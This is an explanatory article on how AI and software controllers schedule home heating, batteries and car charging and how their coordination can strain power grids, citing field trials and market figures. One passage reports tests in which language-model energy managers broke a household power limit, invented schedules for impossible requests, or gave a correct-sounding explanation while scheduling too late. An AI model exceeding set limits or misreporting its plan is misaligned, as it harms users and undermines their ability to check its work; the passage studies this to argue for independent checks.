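# AI-controlled homes, buildings and car chargers on a shared power grid: how they coordinate and how they fail

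## How does a power grid stay balanced, and where do automated homes come in?

Grid balancing is the continuous matching of the electricity that power stations, solar panels and batteries supply to the electricity that customers use. For a long time, people switched things on when they wanted them, and power stations adjusted their output to match. Now software controls when many devices draw power. A *controller* is software that determines when a device or building uses, stores or exports power. It may run inside a thermostat, heat pump, home battery or car charger, or on a company's remote servers. It mostly shifts *flexible load*, which is electricity use that can move to another time with little inconvenience to the user, such as car charging or water heating.

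One such decision hardly matters outside the house, but a hundred thousand in the same minute can matter a great deal, partly because of the physics of the whole grid and partly because of the equipment at the end of the street.

### Balance, frequency and voltage

The wires of a grid store practically no energy, so generators and batteries must at every moment feed in as much power as customers take out, plus what the lines lose as heat. In most conventional power stations, a heavy spinning rotor makes the electricity, and all the rotors on an interconnected grid turn in step. Their speed sets the grid's *frequency*, the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, which is nominally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. If customers suddenly take more power than the stations supply, the rotors give up some of their energy to cover the shortfall and slow down, so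 the frequency falls. If customers suddenly take less, the rotors speed up and the frequency rises. Frequency therefore shows whether the entire grid is in balance, and it is nearly the same at every socket.

A sudden drop in demand can also disturb the grid. Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026) describe one case in *From Barrier to Bridge*, an argument for designing data centres and power grids together. In July 2024, a single transmission fault in Northern Virginia caused about 1.5 gigawatts of data-centre load to drop off within seconds. (A gigawatt, GW, is a thousand megawatts, MW, or a million kilowatts, kW; an electric kettle draws two or three kilowatts.) NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, compared the event to the abrupt loss of a large nuclear plant, although here the grid lost demand rather than supply.

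Grid operators keep *reserves* for such moments: generation, storage or load that they can call on within seconds or minutes to restore balance. The fastest reserves respond automatically to the frequency and stop it from falling further. Slower ones then bring it back to its nominal value, which frees the fast ones for the next disturbance. Switching off a megawatt of air conditioning reduces a shortfall by as much as adding a megawatt of generation, which is why grid operators are interested in homes. If the reserves run out and the frequency keeps falling, protective relays disconnect whole districts to keep the rest of the grid running.

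*Voltage*, loosely the electrical pressure that drives current through an appliance, can be quite different on two streets of the same grid, even though they share a frequency. It drops towards the far end of a line when the homes along it draw a lot of power, and it rises where they export solar or battery power.

The local transformer, which steps the voltage down for a street or a few houses, has its own limit, set mostly by heat. Current above its rating warms the windings and ages the insulation. A transformer can run this way for a while, but hours of overload shorten its life or blow a fuse. On a windy night, a country may have more electricity than it can use and a normal grid frequency, while one street's transformer overheats because every car on the street is charging on cheap wind power. A controller that follows the national price has no information about the transformer unless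 someone supplies it.

### Load diversity

No utility builds enough wire and transformer for all its customers to use everything at once. Utilities rely on *load diversity*, the fact that customers' individual peaks fall at different moments, so that the total is far below their sum. Engineers measure it with a diversity factor:

diversity factor = sum of the individual maximum demands ÷ actual maximum demand of the group

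If 100 homes each reach 10 kW at some point in the day, for example when the oven, dryer and water heater run together, their individual peaks add up to 1,000 kW. A diversity factor of 2 means the group peaks at half that, 500 kW or 5 kW per home, so the network company can install equipment for 500 kW plus a margin. Bashir and colleagues give typical factors of 1.4 to 3.0 for residential feeders, the lines that carry power out from a substation, so the real peak is 29 to 67 per cent below the sum of the individual peaks.

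That factor of 2 depends entirely on homes reaching their peaks at different times, and nothing in the wiring enforces it. Suppose controllers in half of the homes wait for the same cheap hour, so those 50 homes all draw 10 kW at once while the other 50 still draw 5 kW each. The group now needs 750 kW. If all 100 homes do this, the factor falls to 1 and the street needs the full 1,000 kW. This can happen without any new appliances or any change in the day's total consumption.

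A heatwave only partly has this effect. It raises every home's electricity use on the same afternoon, but the compressors still switch on and off at different times. Bashir and colleagues distinguish this correlation in use from synchronisation. A thermostat starts the compressor when the room is slightly too warm and stops it when the room is slightly too cool, and differences in insulation, in heat stored in the walls and in those two thresholds keep neighbours out of step. A shared price or command can remove these differences in timing because it reaches every device at once.

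As long as appliances ran independently of one another, grid operators could also manage with very little information about their customers. The same paper points out that operators balanced total generation against total demand, and that traditional meters recorded cumulative use without showing which appliance drew the power or why.

### From the grid operator to the thermostat

A household owns or leases the device, sets its comfort limits and can usually override an outside command. The device maker writes the software and often keeps a permanent connection to the device. An *aggregator* is a company that controls many customers' devices and offers their combined effect to a utility or market. A fleet that an aggregator runs like a single power station is called a *virtual power plant*. The local network company looks after the feeders and transformers, and the grid operator balances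 a whole region. Regulators approve tariffs and write the rules for taking part.

One firm often holds several of these roles. Sunrun, an American company that installs and leases home solar panels and batteries, is also an aggregator. In Arizona, the utilities call on the devices directly. Arizona Public Service's thermostat programme has a summer effect of 160 MW, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Your home could help run data centers. How virtual power plants work*.

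In California, a high electricity price may start a signal down this chain. The California Independent System Operator, which runs the grid for most of the state, also runs a market that sets a price for each hour of the next day. When that price goes above $200 per megawatt-hour, it triggers an event in the Demand Side Grid Support programme, through which the state pays for help from customers' devices (pv magazine USA, 2025). The signal then goes to an aggregator's platform, such as Leap's. According to Leap's *Distributed Battery Exports Critical to California's Growth* (2026), grid operators and utilities pay Leap for flexible capacity, and Leap sends an instruction, or dispatch, to device companies, which use their own control software to change what the devices do.

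The last link is the home thermostat. ecobee, a thermostat maker, says that its Grid Resiliency service makes small temporary changes to the temperature setting during an event, and that the owner can opt out at any time. On a hot day the setting goes up a little and the compressor runs less. Across 11 events in summer 2025, the average reduction was 0.65 kW per device. This is called *demand response*, a change in electricity use because of a price, a request or a remote command. The route described here is a composite, because the three descriptions come from different schemes, but each link in it exists.

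This chain can leave out the local network company. Virtual power plants have mostly been paid for serving the wider grid, and payment for helping a particular feeder is recent. pv magazine USA's *Ohm Analytics 2025 VPP market report reveals 21% growth in overall capacity* (2026) names a National Grid programme from late 2025 as the first to pay extra for devices on feeders that are short of capacity.

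### Tariffs

A controller can also respond to the household's electricity price, without an aggregator. Under a *fixed* tariff, a kilowatt-hour costs the same at every hour, so moving load to another time saves no money. A *time-of-use* tariff divides the day into blocks, for example with a cheap night rate and an expensive early evening, and the supplier sets the blocks and their prices months ahead. A *real-time* tariff follows the wholesale market and changes every hour or more often, though suppliers commonly publish the next day's prices the afternoon before. Everyone on a time-of-use tariff has the same cheap hours and knows them well in advance. Under real-time prices, the cheap hours vary from day to day, but customers in one price area still share them on any given day.

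Whether prices or commands work better is still disputed. Seth Frader-Thompson, who founded the aggregator EnergyHub, thinks relying on prices alone is harder. *Let's Dig a Little Deeper into Virtual Power Plants (VPPs)*, ESG University's summary of a podcast interview from January 2026, reports his observation that the largest virtual power plants have developed in the United States, often under regulated utilities, and not in the countries with more dynamic retail prices. However, he sells the alternative to relying on prices, and his observation is little evidence of what prices could do with better software.

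### How many devices, and how many gigawatts

The consultancy Wood Mackenzie publishes the most widely quoted totals for virtual power plant capacity in North America. Its figures are 33 GW in 2024, 37.5 GW in 2025 and 47.2 GW in 2026, including capacity from factories, shops and offices. Energy-Storage.news' *North American virtual power plants added 4.5GW of new capacity in 2024* reports the first two figures, and T&D World's *Virtual Power Plant Capacity Increases 25.9% Year-Over-Year to 47.2 GW* reports the third.

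Homes make up a smaller part. Berg Insight's *The Residential Virtual Power Plant Software Market* estimates that 13.9 million home devices in Europe and North America were connected to a virtual power plant platform at the end of 2025. *Residential Virtual Power Plant Software Market Research 2026* (2026), an announcement of the same study, gives 10.6 million devices with 13.9 GW of flexible capacity in North America, and 3.3 million with 9.0 GW in Europe. Ohm Analytics separately found over 38 GW enrolled in the United States at the end of 2025, according to pv magazine USA. About a third of that was residential, or nearly 13 GW, which supports the North American figure reasonably well.

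The Berg Insight numbers work out to 1.3 kW per device in North America and 2.7 kW in Europe. The mix of devices probably explains most of that gap. Thermostats make up the vast majority of the American fleet, while in Europe smart heating is the largest category and car chargers are second.

Far more devices are installed in people's homes than are enrolled in any programme. Ben Brown, head of the aggregator Renew Home, told Smart Cities Dive in June 2026 that about 20 million American homes have a smart thermostat, out of some 80 million with heating or cooling that a controller could manage. *US installs record 18.9 GW of energy storage in 2025* (pv magazine, 2026) reports 2.7 GW of new home batteries in the United States that year, 92 per cent more than in 2024. Chargers are harder to count. Berg Insight's announcement ranks them without giving a number. The U.S. Department of Energy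 (2025) lists 18.5 GW of flexible car-charging demand, but this is a Wood Mackenzie estimate for 2024 of how much demand could be shifted, not how much was under anyone's control. In the same table, the 33 GW then in virtual power plants equals 19.5 per cent of all installed distributed energy resources, which also include rooftop solar and small generators.

Company announcements need more careful reading because they mix what devices could do with what they have done. In June 2026, Sunrun (2026), Tesla and Renew Home announced that together they could offer 16.8 GW to data centres and utilities. According to a footnote, this figure adds the rated capacity of every installed battery to the load that connected thermostats could shift in one peak hour. Smart Cities Dive breaks it into 7.8 GW of batteries and about 9 GW of heating and cooling. By October, Renew Home had changed its name to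 Everyday Electric (2026), which stated that it coordinates "6+ GW" without explaining how that relates to the 9 GW of heating and cooling.

Enrolled capacity is a narrower measure because it covers only devices whose owners have joined a programme. For summer 2026, Sunrun (2026) reported more than 80,000 Californian households with over 110,000 batteries, able to supply up to 425 MW. Delivered capacity is the power that devices actually supply. In June 2025, Sunrun (2025) claimed it could dispatch 650 MW nationally; in February 2026, Sunrun (2026) put the combined peak output for 2025 at 416 MW. Only the lower figure measures actual output, but the difference does not necessarily mean that batteries failed, since the 17 programmes involved may never have used all the available capacity at once. The gap is wider for thermostats. ecobee reports 108 MW across three regional markets in 2025,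 from more than 143,000 enrolled devices, compared with a "potential" of 2.8 GW.

The best-documented delivery was a test in California on July 29, 2025, when several aggregators discharged their batteries together. Hledik, Peters and Lohiya (2025), in *Assessing VPP Performance*, used five-minute readings to calculate an average output of 535 MW between 7 and 9 p.m. Most of that was beyond what the batteries delivered on an ordinary evening. Sunrun and Tesla commissioned the analysis and supplied the data.

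Larger events followed in 2026, according to the companies' own figures. Sunrun (2026) reported that about 140,000 batteries supplied 580 MW on September 9, after the day-ahead price crossed the $200 threshold. Sunrun (2026) also reported that the same two companies' fleets reached 669 MW on October 5 and 745 MW on October 6, during a heatwave. These figures are peaks, so they are not directly comparable with the two-hour average from 2025. The October 6 record is about a fifth of the 3.6 GW of batteries that the companies count in California, and about 1.6 per cent of 47,571 MW, the highest hourly demand that Bashir and colleagues list for the state's grid operator.

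That is still a modest share for the Californian grid as a whole, but home batteries can outweigh demand on a single street. Leap puts the output of a leading home battery at 4 kW or more, against an average afternoon load of 1 to 2 kW per household. If most homes on a street have such a battery, dispatching them together can send power backwards through the transformer.

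## How does an AI controller decide when to heat, cool or charge?

Some controllers follow fixed rules, such as "charge after midnight". Others use *model predictive control* (MPC), which plans ahead with a model of the building or battery, takes the first step of the plan, then plans again. Others use *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which software learns a control rule by trial and error from a numerical reward. All of them face the same problem, so one description covers them all.

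### The decision problem

At each step, usually every few minutes to an hour, the controller chooses an *action*, such as a charging power or a thermostat setting. The choice depends on the *state*, which is the information available at that moment: the indoor temperature or the charge in the battery, along with the time and the forecasts of price and weather. The action and the weather together produce the next state. The aim is to keep this sum low over the coming day:

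total cost = sum over all hours of (price × energy used + comfort weight × degrees away from the target temperature)

In reinforcement learning, the *reward* is the same quantity with a minus sign. Somebody has to choose the comfort weight, which converts discomfort into money. If the weight is $3 per degree per hour and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, one hour at one degree below the target counts as much as using 20 kWh.

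The controller also has to plan around limits, such as a heat pump's maximum power, a battery's maximum charge and the range of comfortable room temperatures. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 104 papers on trials in real buildings. Most of the MPC controllers treated equipment limits as absolute, but many penalized plans that left the temperature range instead of forbidding them. If the range were absolute, the software could have no permitted plan when a house is already too cold.

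### Fixed rules, and a car that must be ready by 7 a.m.

An ordinary thermostat responds only to the current room temperature, and a charging timer responds only to the time. Neither calculates costs or needs information about the building, so both are cheap to install and easy to check. But the thermostat cannot warm the house at 5 a.m. to avoid high electricity prices later that morning, because its rule doesn't account for future conditions.

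Suppose a car needs 20 kWh by 7 a.m. and its charger delivers 7 kW. A timer would start charging at midnight, whatever the price. An optimiser uses the night's prices (invented for this example) to find the cheapest way to deliver 20 kWh by the deadline, with at most 7 kWh in any hour. It doesn't have to weigh comfort against cost, so it fills the cheapest hours first.

| Hour starting | Price (cents per kWh) | Timer (kWh) | Optimiser (kWh) |
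|---|---|---|---|
| 11 p.m. | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Midnight | 18 | 7 | 0 |
| 1 a.m. | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 a.m. | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 a.m. | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| 4 a.m. | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 a.m. | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 a.m. | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| **Cost** | | **$2.92** | **$1.79** |

The optimiser saves 39 per cent. If the house may draw only 9 kW and the heat pump needs 3 kW of that from 3 to 4 a.m., the car can take only 6 kWh in that hour, which is its cheapest. It has to take 7 kWh in the hour from 4 a.m., which raises the bill to $1.81. A timer that ignored the heat pump could exceed the limit on another night.

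Real prices can produce larger gaps. *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (Jonah, Moses and colleagues, 2026) simulated a week in a British home with a car charger, a washing machine and a dishwasher, using archived half-hourly prices. The week cost £51.27 with a midnight timer and £24.62 with an optimiser that used only the published prices. A rule that started each appliance in its cheapest half-hour cost £55.33, more than the timer. The rule ignored prices after the first half-hour, although the appliances, once started, had to run for one and a half to six hours.

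### Model predictive control

Heating is harder to schedule than a car, because a house loses heat at a rate that depends on the weather and on the building. An MPC controller therefore needs a model. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, used a very small one for an occupied house in Indiana:

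C × (change in T per hour) = (Tm − T) ÷ Rm + (Tout − T) ÷ Rout + Q

T is the indoor temperature, Tout is the outdoor temperature, and Tm is the temperature of the heavy parts of the building, such as walls and floors. C is the heat needed to warm the indoor space by one degree. Rm is the resistance to heat flow from the heavy parts to the indoor space, and Rout is the resistance to heat flow from the indoor space to the outdoors. Q is the total heat from the heat pump, the sun, people and appliances.

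From about a month of past data, the researchers estimated C at 6.5 kWh per degree, Rout at 2.04 degrees per kilowatt, Rm at 1.06 and Tm at 20.6 °C. If it is 20 °C indoors and 0 °C outside, the model predicts that the house loses 9.8 kW to the outdoors and gains 0.6 kW from the walls. With no other heat, the indoor temperature initially falls at about 1.4 degrees an hour. The controller can use such predictions to work out how early to start heating and how long the house will stay warm enough with the heating off.

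Every hour, the controller read the indoor temperature and downloaded a weather forecast. It then searched for the heating plan with the lowest cost over the next 24 hours, including a charge for the day's highest power draw. It sent only the first hour of the plan to the thermostat, as a temperature setting rounded to the nearest half degree. It planned again an hour later from new measurements, so an error in the forecast or the model affected one hour's setting before the next correction.

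### Reinforcement learning

An RL controller, usually called an agent, can do without such a model. One classic method, Q-learning, stores an estimate of the total future reward for each combination of state and action. After each action, it moves the estimate a little towards what actually happened:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward received + best estimate from the next state − old estimate)

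Suppose the car still needs 20 kWh at 2 a.m., and the agent's stored estimate for charging now is −200 cents. Charging for that hour costs 63 cents, and the best estimate for finishing the job from there is −116 cents, so the two together come to −179 cents. (The full formula also gives later rewards slightly less weight.) With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent moves its stored estimate a tenth of the way towards −179, from −200 to −197.9 cents. After very many nights, the estimates become accurate enough that the agent can schedule charging well by choosing the action with the highest estimate. The state has to include the prices, or the agent would learn estimates only for an average night.

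Few people would want to live in a house while a reinforcement learning (RL) agent is in the early stages of learning to control it, so developers usually train the agent in a simulator. But someone has to build a simulator of the house, which brings back much of the work that RL was meant to avoid. Khabbazi and colleagues state that every RL agent in the trials they reviewed had trained in a simulator first. Mulayim and colleagues list one exception, a Belgian test room where the agent learned from 15 days of direct interaction.

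Mulayim's group tried a compromise called Ibex-RL. It uses the same kind of thermal model and 24-hour plan as their MPC controller, but it learns the model's numbers and the cost weights. It first learns by imitating records of the existing thermostat, then through daily updates in the house. As the researchers point out, the distinction between the two methods is unclear here.

### Field trials

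Khabbazi and colleagues found 2,892 papers on model predictive control and reinforcement learning (RL) for heating and cooling, but only 4 per cent describe trials in real buildings. Of these, 11 papers test RL in commercial buildings and three test it in homes. An earlier review by Wang and Hong, which *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) still cites, found that 11 per cent of RL building studies had reached real buildings. Mulayim and colleagues found only 43 days of published RL testing in homes before their own.

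The trial ran a model predictive control (MPC) system and a reinforcement learning (RL) system for about a month each in the same 208-square-metre house and compared both with a constant thermostat setting. After adjustment for outdoor temperature, MPC used 18.1 per cent less heat pump energy and RL used 20.9 per cent less. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 30.9 per cent for MPC and 2.6 to 38.3 per cent for RL, are too wide to show which controller was better. The two also ran in different winters, with 23 usable days each.

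Much of the saving came from keeping the house colder. The average indoor temperature was 19.9 °C in the baseline, 19.1 °C under MPC and 18.3 °C under RL. Adjusting for this as well reduced the savings to 11.3 per cent for MPC and 8.0 per cent for RL. These figures are a fairer measure of how much the software saved by running the equipment better.

*Prime Time for Model-Predictive Control* (Pritoni, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports larger effects in preliminary results from four MPC projects in California between 2022 and 2025. The controllers responded to prices that changed through the day.

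| Site | Load cut during six expensive hours | Cost saving on the controlled equipment |
|---|---|---|
| One house (car, air conditioner, dryer, dishwasher) | 50–80% | 50–70% |
| Six small commercial sites | about 30% | about 10% |
| One large office | 40–65% | 50–60% |
| One university campus | about 80% | about 10% |

The prices were invented, so nobody's bill fell by these amounts, and a steeper price curve would have produced a larger saving. The load reductions are more informative because they measure how much electricity use the controllers could move out of the expensive hours. In the office, the old system had been heating and cooling at the same time, and stopping this produced much of the saving.

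Khabbazi and colleagues judge that 71 per cent of the trials they reviewed used methods that may give unreliable results. In the remaining trials, cost savings averaged 16 per cent in homes and 13 per cent in commercial buildings, weighted by duration. These are probably the best general figures available.

Studies often control a few rooms and ignore the rest of the building, which can make savings look larger than they are. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) simulates a five-day cold snap in which a controller ran a quarter of the floor area. The controller appeared to cut that area's heating cost by 18 per cent, or $1.83. But the cooler rooms drew heat through the inner walls, which added $1.21 to the cost of heating the rest. The real saving was $0.62 on a bill of $40.66, about 1.5 per cent. Of 80 papers on commercial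 buildings, 46 tested control in only part of the building, and none of those explicitly corrected for this effect.

Even a real saving may not cover the cost of installation. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that setting up their software in another house would take nine working days for model predictive control (MPC) and six for reinforcement learning (RL). They also estimate that one day of this work could cost more than $1,000, as much as a typical home would save in several years.

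### How a single controller fails

The Indiana house is an example of a poorly set reward. Ibex-RL started with almost no internal penalty for temperature errors, so it let the house get cold, and the occupants complained on the second day. Its updates quickly raised the penalty. Two more complaints came about three weeks into the trial, when the house was at 18 °C, the temperature the occupants had requested for that hour. More learning would not have fixed this, because the target did not fully describe comfort.

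A building may also differ from the data used to train its controller. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026), an agent trained in a digital twin (a detailed simulation of one particular building) and then ran the real home without further training. It behaved steadily, but the simulation had not reproduced the sun's heat accurately. Ibex-RL also modeled solar heating incorrectly. Its past data came mostly from days with a constant thermostat setting, which reveal little about how a house responds, and its estimate of solar heating drifted below zero, meaning that its model treated sunshine as cooling the house. It still saved energy despite this error.

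Sensors and data links cause more ordinary trouble. Both Indiana controllers used a temperature sensor in the return air duct, while the thermostat used its own sensor elsewhere and often stopped the heating early. A lost internet command does little lasting harm to a fixed MPC model, but a learning agent may record the command as carried out and learn from a result it did not cause. The controller can prevent this by reading the setting back from the thermostat before using that hour as training data. Communication and measurement faults interrupted the RL trial five times, for about seven days in total. Pritoni and colleagues found similar weaknesses in California, where researchers had to keep watching the systems.

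### Hard limits around the controller

Engineers contain such failures with simple rules that the learned part cannot change. In Indiana, a separate layer of software blocked any thermostat setting below 17 °C, whichever controller was running. The planning software also limited the power of the heat pump and the backup heater, and the thermostat's firmware restricted the settings it would accept. The learned controller started by imitating the old thermostat, which made erratic early behaviour less likely but did not rule it out.

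The Californian house needed faster protection because charging a car while running a dryer and an air conditioner can overload its electrical panel within seconds. An MPC layer planned 24 hours ahead, and a rule-based layer below it checked the current several times a second and cut back flexible devices before the total reached the panel's limit. This meant the plan could be wrong without tripping the main breaker.

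Hard limits prevent only the problems their designers specified. The 17 °C floor could not have prevented the two later complaints, which came at 18 °C. Similarly, a panel limit protects one house's wiring but does not account for the transformer outside.

### Language models as home energy managers

A large language model can turn an instruction such as "have the car ready before work" into a schedule, so the user doesn't have to enter technical settings. In *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (2025), all three models tested found the best schedule for a washing machine, but only one succeeded in every case with three appliances. Jonah and colleagues later found that performance depended heavily on how the model issued its commands. When five models could call scheduling functions directly, instead of writing text for other software to interpret, four scheduled every requested appliance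 and the fifth scheduled 97 per cent. Over the simulated week, the three commercial models' schedules cost between £24.63 and £25.00, almost as little as the optimiser's.

The models did much worse when a cheap schedule conflicted with a limit. Across 13 such scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved correctly in 92 per cent of runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 86, Qwen-3 in 72, GPT-4o-mini in 65 and Llama-3.3 in 50. GPT-4o-mini broke a 9 kW household limit every time. Qwen-3 and Llama-3.3 sometimes invented schedules for impossible requests. In one test with no time to spare, Claude and Gemini stated the 6:30 a.m. deadline correctly but scheduled the start half an hour too late. These tests used archived data and no real appliances, and newer models have since appeared, so the percentages don't show how well the best current systems would perform.

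The late starts are the most troublesome result, because a user who read the explanation would have found nothing wrong. Jonah and colleagues therefore want non-AI software to check every schedule against the deadlines and power limits before any device acts on it. Slow responses also limit what a language model can do. The agent in *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems in Smart Buildings* (2025) took 19 seconds on average to control a device, which is fast enough to plan a night's charging but far too slow to protect an electrical panel.

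### The price as a given

In the cost formula, the price is an external input that the controller's own electricity use does not change. This is a good approximation for one car, because 7 kW makes no noticeable difference to a wholesale market.

The trials could not test what happens when the approximation fails. The California prices came from a research server and stayed the same whatever the buildings did, and the British prices were historical. But any optimiser given the same car, deadline and prices as in the example above would also schedule charging from 2 to 5 a.m., and its plan would still assume a price of 8 cents at 3 a.m. even if every other car in the region were scheduled to charge at the same time.

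## How do controllers negotiate with a utility and with one another?

In the example of the cars that all charge from 2 to 5 a.m., each optimiser plans without information about the others. Five common methods either supply that information or work without it.

| Arrangement | What the device receives | What it sends | Who decides when it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | An instruction, such as a new temperature setting | Status, meter readings, any opt-out | The utility or aggregator, unless the owner overrides it |
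| Broadcast price | A price for each period | Only meter readings for the bill | The controller |
| Local auction | A clearing price | A bid: a price and an amount of power | The controller's bid and the clearing price together |
| Repeated exchange | Expected prices for the coming hours | A plan for the same hours | The controller, after several revisions |
| Household trading | A price and the amount traded | An offer to buy or sell | The controller; the trade mainly settles who pays whom |

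One utility can use several of these methods at once. AEP Ohio offered its customers two time-of-day tariffs, two direct-control programmes and an auction, according to *Smart Grid Technologies Cut Emissions and Costs in Ohio*.

### Commands and broadcast prices

With a direct command, the utility or aggregator chooses the time and size of the change, as in ecobee's thermostat events. The response is fairly predictable, but the sender may know little about the homes. An instruction to raise every thermostat setting by two degrees applies equally to a house that is already too warm and one that has just cooled down.

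When a utility broadcasts a price, each controller decides how to respond, using local information such as the room temperature or the time by which the car must be charged. The utility needs no information about the house, but it learns only afterwards how much load has moved.

In the Olympic Peninsula Project, a field trial in the north-western United States in 2006 and 2007, software switched water heaters off at random, with a probability that depended on the price. Only some heaters therefore switched off, although all received the same price. Hammerstrom, Ambrosio and colleagues (2007) explain in *Pacific Northwest GridWise™ Testbed Demonstration Projects* that the software used this method because it had no temperature reading to show how urgently each heater needed power. For one comfort setting, the probability was zero at or below the previous day's average price, 34 per cent at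 one standard deviation above it and 48 per cent at two.

Two technical standards cover much of the communication between utilities and these controllers. OpenADR (Open Automated Demand Response) connects a utility's or aggregator's server to a building's energy management system or a device maker's cloud. Its central message is an event, which has a start time, a duration and either a price or a requested change in load. The customer's system can opt out of an event, and it sends back reports such as meter readings. IEEE 2030.5 also carries prices and load-control events, but it gives more detailed control over solar and battery inverters, such as capping their exports or setting how they respond to voltage. It also lets a car charger request an amount of energy within a time window and receive a reservation in return.

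Neither standard specifies how a street should share its transformer. Someone still has to write that logic and run it on a server.

### One round of a local auction

Engineers call market-based control of devices *transactive control*. In the Olympic Peninsula version, software collected bids from loads and offers from generators every five minutes, then calculated one price for everyone. An air conditioner's thermostat worked out its bid from the room temperature:

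bid = average price + (current temperature − desired temperature) × k × σ ÷ (temperature limit − desired temperature)

The average price and the standard deviation, σ, come from the previous 24 hours of prices. The household chooses a desired temperature and a comfort setting, and the software translates the comfort setting into k and the temperature limit. A larger k makes the bid rise faster as the room warms.

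Suppose three houses share a feeder and all want 22 °C. The price has averaged 10 cents per kilowatt-hour with a standard deviation of 2 cents, and each air conditioner draws 3 kW. (These numbers are invented.)

| House | Room now (°C) | Temperature limit (°C) | k | Bid (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24.0 | 25 | 3 | 14 |
| B | 23.5 | 25 | 2 | 12 |
| C | 23.0 | 26 | 2 | 11 |

Lights, fridges and everything else on the feeder use 14 kW. The auction treats this as load that will run at any price; the Olympic Peninsula software entered it at $9,999 per megawatt-hour. If the feeder had spare capacity, the price would equal the wholesale price, say 9 cents, and all three air conditioners would run, bringing the total to 23 kW. But the feeder is limited to 20 kW, which leaves room for only two of them. Any price between 11 and 12 cents keeps A and B running and C off. This example uses the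 midpoint, 11.5 cents.

Each thermostat then uses the formula in reverse to turn the price into a temporary temperature setting. At 11.5 cents, the setting is about 22.8 °C in House A, 23.1 °C in House B and 23.5 °C in House C. Houses A and B are warmer than their settings, so their air conditioners run. House C is at 23 °C, below its setting, so its air conditioner stays off.

The auction runs again five minutes later. After a few rounds, House A may have cooled to 23.4 °C and House B to 23 °C, while House C has warmed to 23.5 °C. Their bids are now 12.8, 11.3 and 11.5 cents, so C runs and B waits. The houses take turns even though each device sends the auction software only a price and an amount of power, not a room temperature.

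### The Olympic Peninsula and Ohio trials

The Olympic Peninsula Project ran for about a year, until March 2007. It recruited 112 homes, short of its target of 200. About a quarter had real-time prices and submitted bids, and the rest paid a fixed price or a time-of-use tariff, or served as a control group. Municipal water pumps, an office building and backup generators also took part. These sites were too scattered to share a real feeder, so software added up their loads as though one line supplied them all and set that line's limit at 1,500, 750 or 500 kW at different times. Some of the generators were also simulated. Each household had an account of real money from which the project deducted its electricity costs, and the household kept whatever was left.

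In more than 100,000 auctions, the virtual feeder exceeded its limit once, when it carried 520 kW instead of 500 kW for five minutes.

Hammerstrom and colleagues estimate the peak reduction in two ways. Compared with the load expected at a constant average price, the peak fell by about 5 per cent under the 750 kW limit and by up to 20 per cent under the 500 kW limit. When they compared the power drawn through the feeder, the average reductions were 19 and 30 per cent. The second comparison also counts power from local generators as a reduction, which probably explains much of the difference.

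The homes could have supplied only a small part of either figure. The project controlled about 75 kW of appliances in price-responsive homes, while total demand bids peaked at more than 1,200 kW. The trial is therefore better evidence that an auction can keep a mix of loads and generators within a limit than that thermostats alone can do so.

Among the homes, only the time-of-use group showed a consistently measurable reduction in electricity use during peak hours, and its controllers submitted no bids. The comparison is a little unfair to the auction because it averages over all days, while real-time homes cut back only when the feeder was short of capacity. Still, the trial gave no clear sign that bidding outperformed a simple tariff in homes.

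The participants' heating moved into the early morning, when prices were lowest, although the thermostats could not forecast prices. Several participants complained that on winter nights their rooms became warmer than they had requested. The auction had less effect during severe cold in early December, when few homes were warm enough to delay heating.

AEP Ohio's trial used real feeders and a tariff that the state's regulator had approved. *AEP Ohio gridSMART Demonstration Project Real-Time Pricing Demonstration Analysis* (Widergren, Subbarao and colleagues, 2014) covers 192 homes on four feeders from June to September 2013. Only the homes' air conditioners submitted bids. Participants were promised an annual bill no higher than under the flat rate, according to *Customer Engagement in AEP gridSMART Residential Transactive System* (2014).

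The researchers created 96 artificial shortages, nearly all lasting two or four hours, by setting a feeder's limit 10 per cent below its load at the time. Fifteen minutes after the start, the participating homes' load was 8.6 per cent lower on average, relative to a control group. The margin of error was 4.2 percentage points at 63 per cent confidence, which is looser than the usual 95 per cent. For four-hour tests at peak times on hot days, the estimate was 22.5 per cent with a margin of 23.1 points, so the size of the effect is unclear for the periods when it would have mattered most.

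Widergren and colleagues also report that, in simulations where 35 per cent of homes took part, peak demand fell by about 5 per cent across the wider system and nearly 8 per cent on a local feeder.

The Ohio trial did not really test how an auction shares out limited capacity. Only about a tenth of the households on the four feeders took part, so during a shortage, even switching off all their air conditioners could not bring the load below the limit, and the price rose to its cap. At other times the price equalled the supply price. The bids therefore never set the price, and the thermostats were in effect responding to a broadcast price. In the three-house example, by contrast, the bids determine which house waits.

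In the trial, installers estimated each air conditioner's power from a table, and most units drew more power than they bid. Frequent shortages raised the 24-hour average and standard deviation of the price, which weakened the thermostats' response to later high prices. At most 5 per cent of households overrode their thermostats in any two-hour test, and at most 10 per cent did in any four-hour test.

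Even when an auction works, devices may still draw power at the same time. In a simulation by Nazir and Hiskens, thermostats under transactive control created new peaks in demand, according to the literature review in Hirth's *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new load peaks* (2026).

### Repeated exchange of prices and plans

A five-minute auction suits an air conditioner, which can wait for one round and run in the next. A car may need several hours of charging before morning, and the best hours depend on what other cars will do later in the night. The car's controller can instead send a coordinator its plan for the whole night. The coordinator adds up all the plans, calculates each hour's price from the total load in that hour, and sends the prices back. The controllers revise their plans, and the exchange repeats until the plans stop changing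 and charging can begin.

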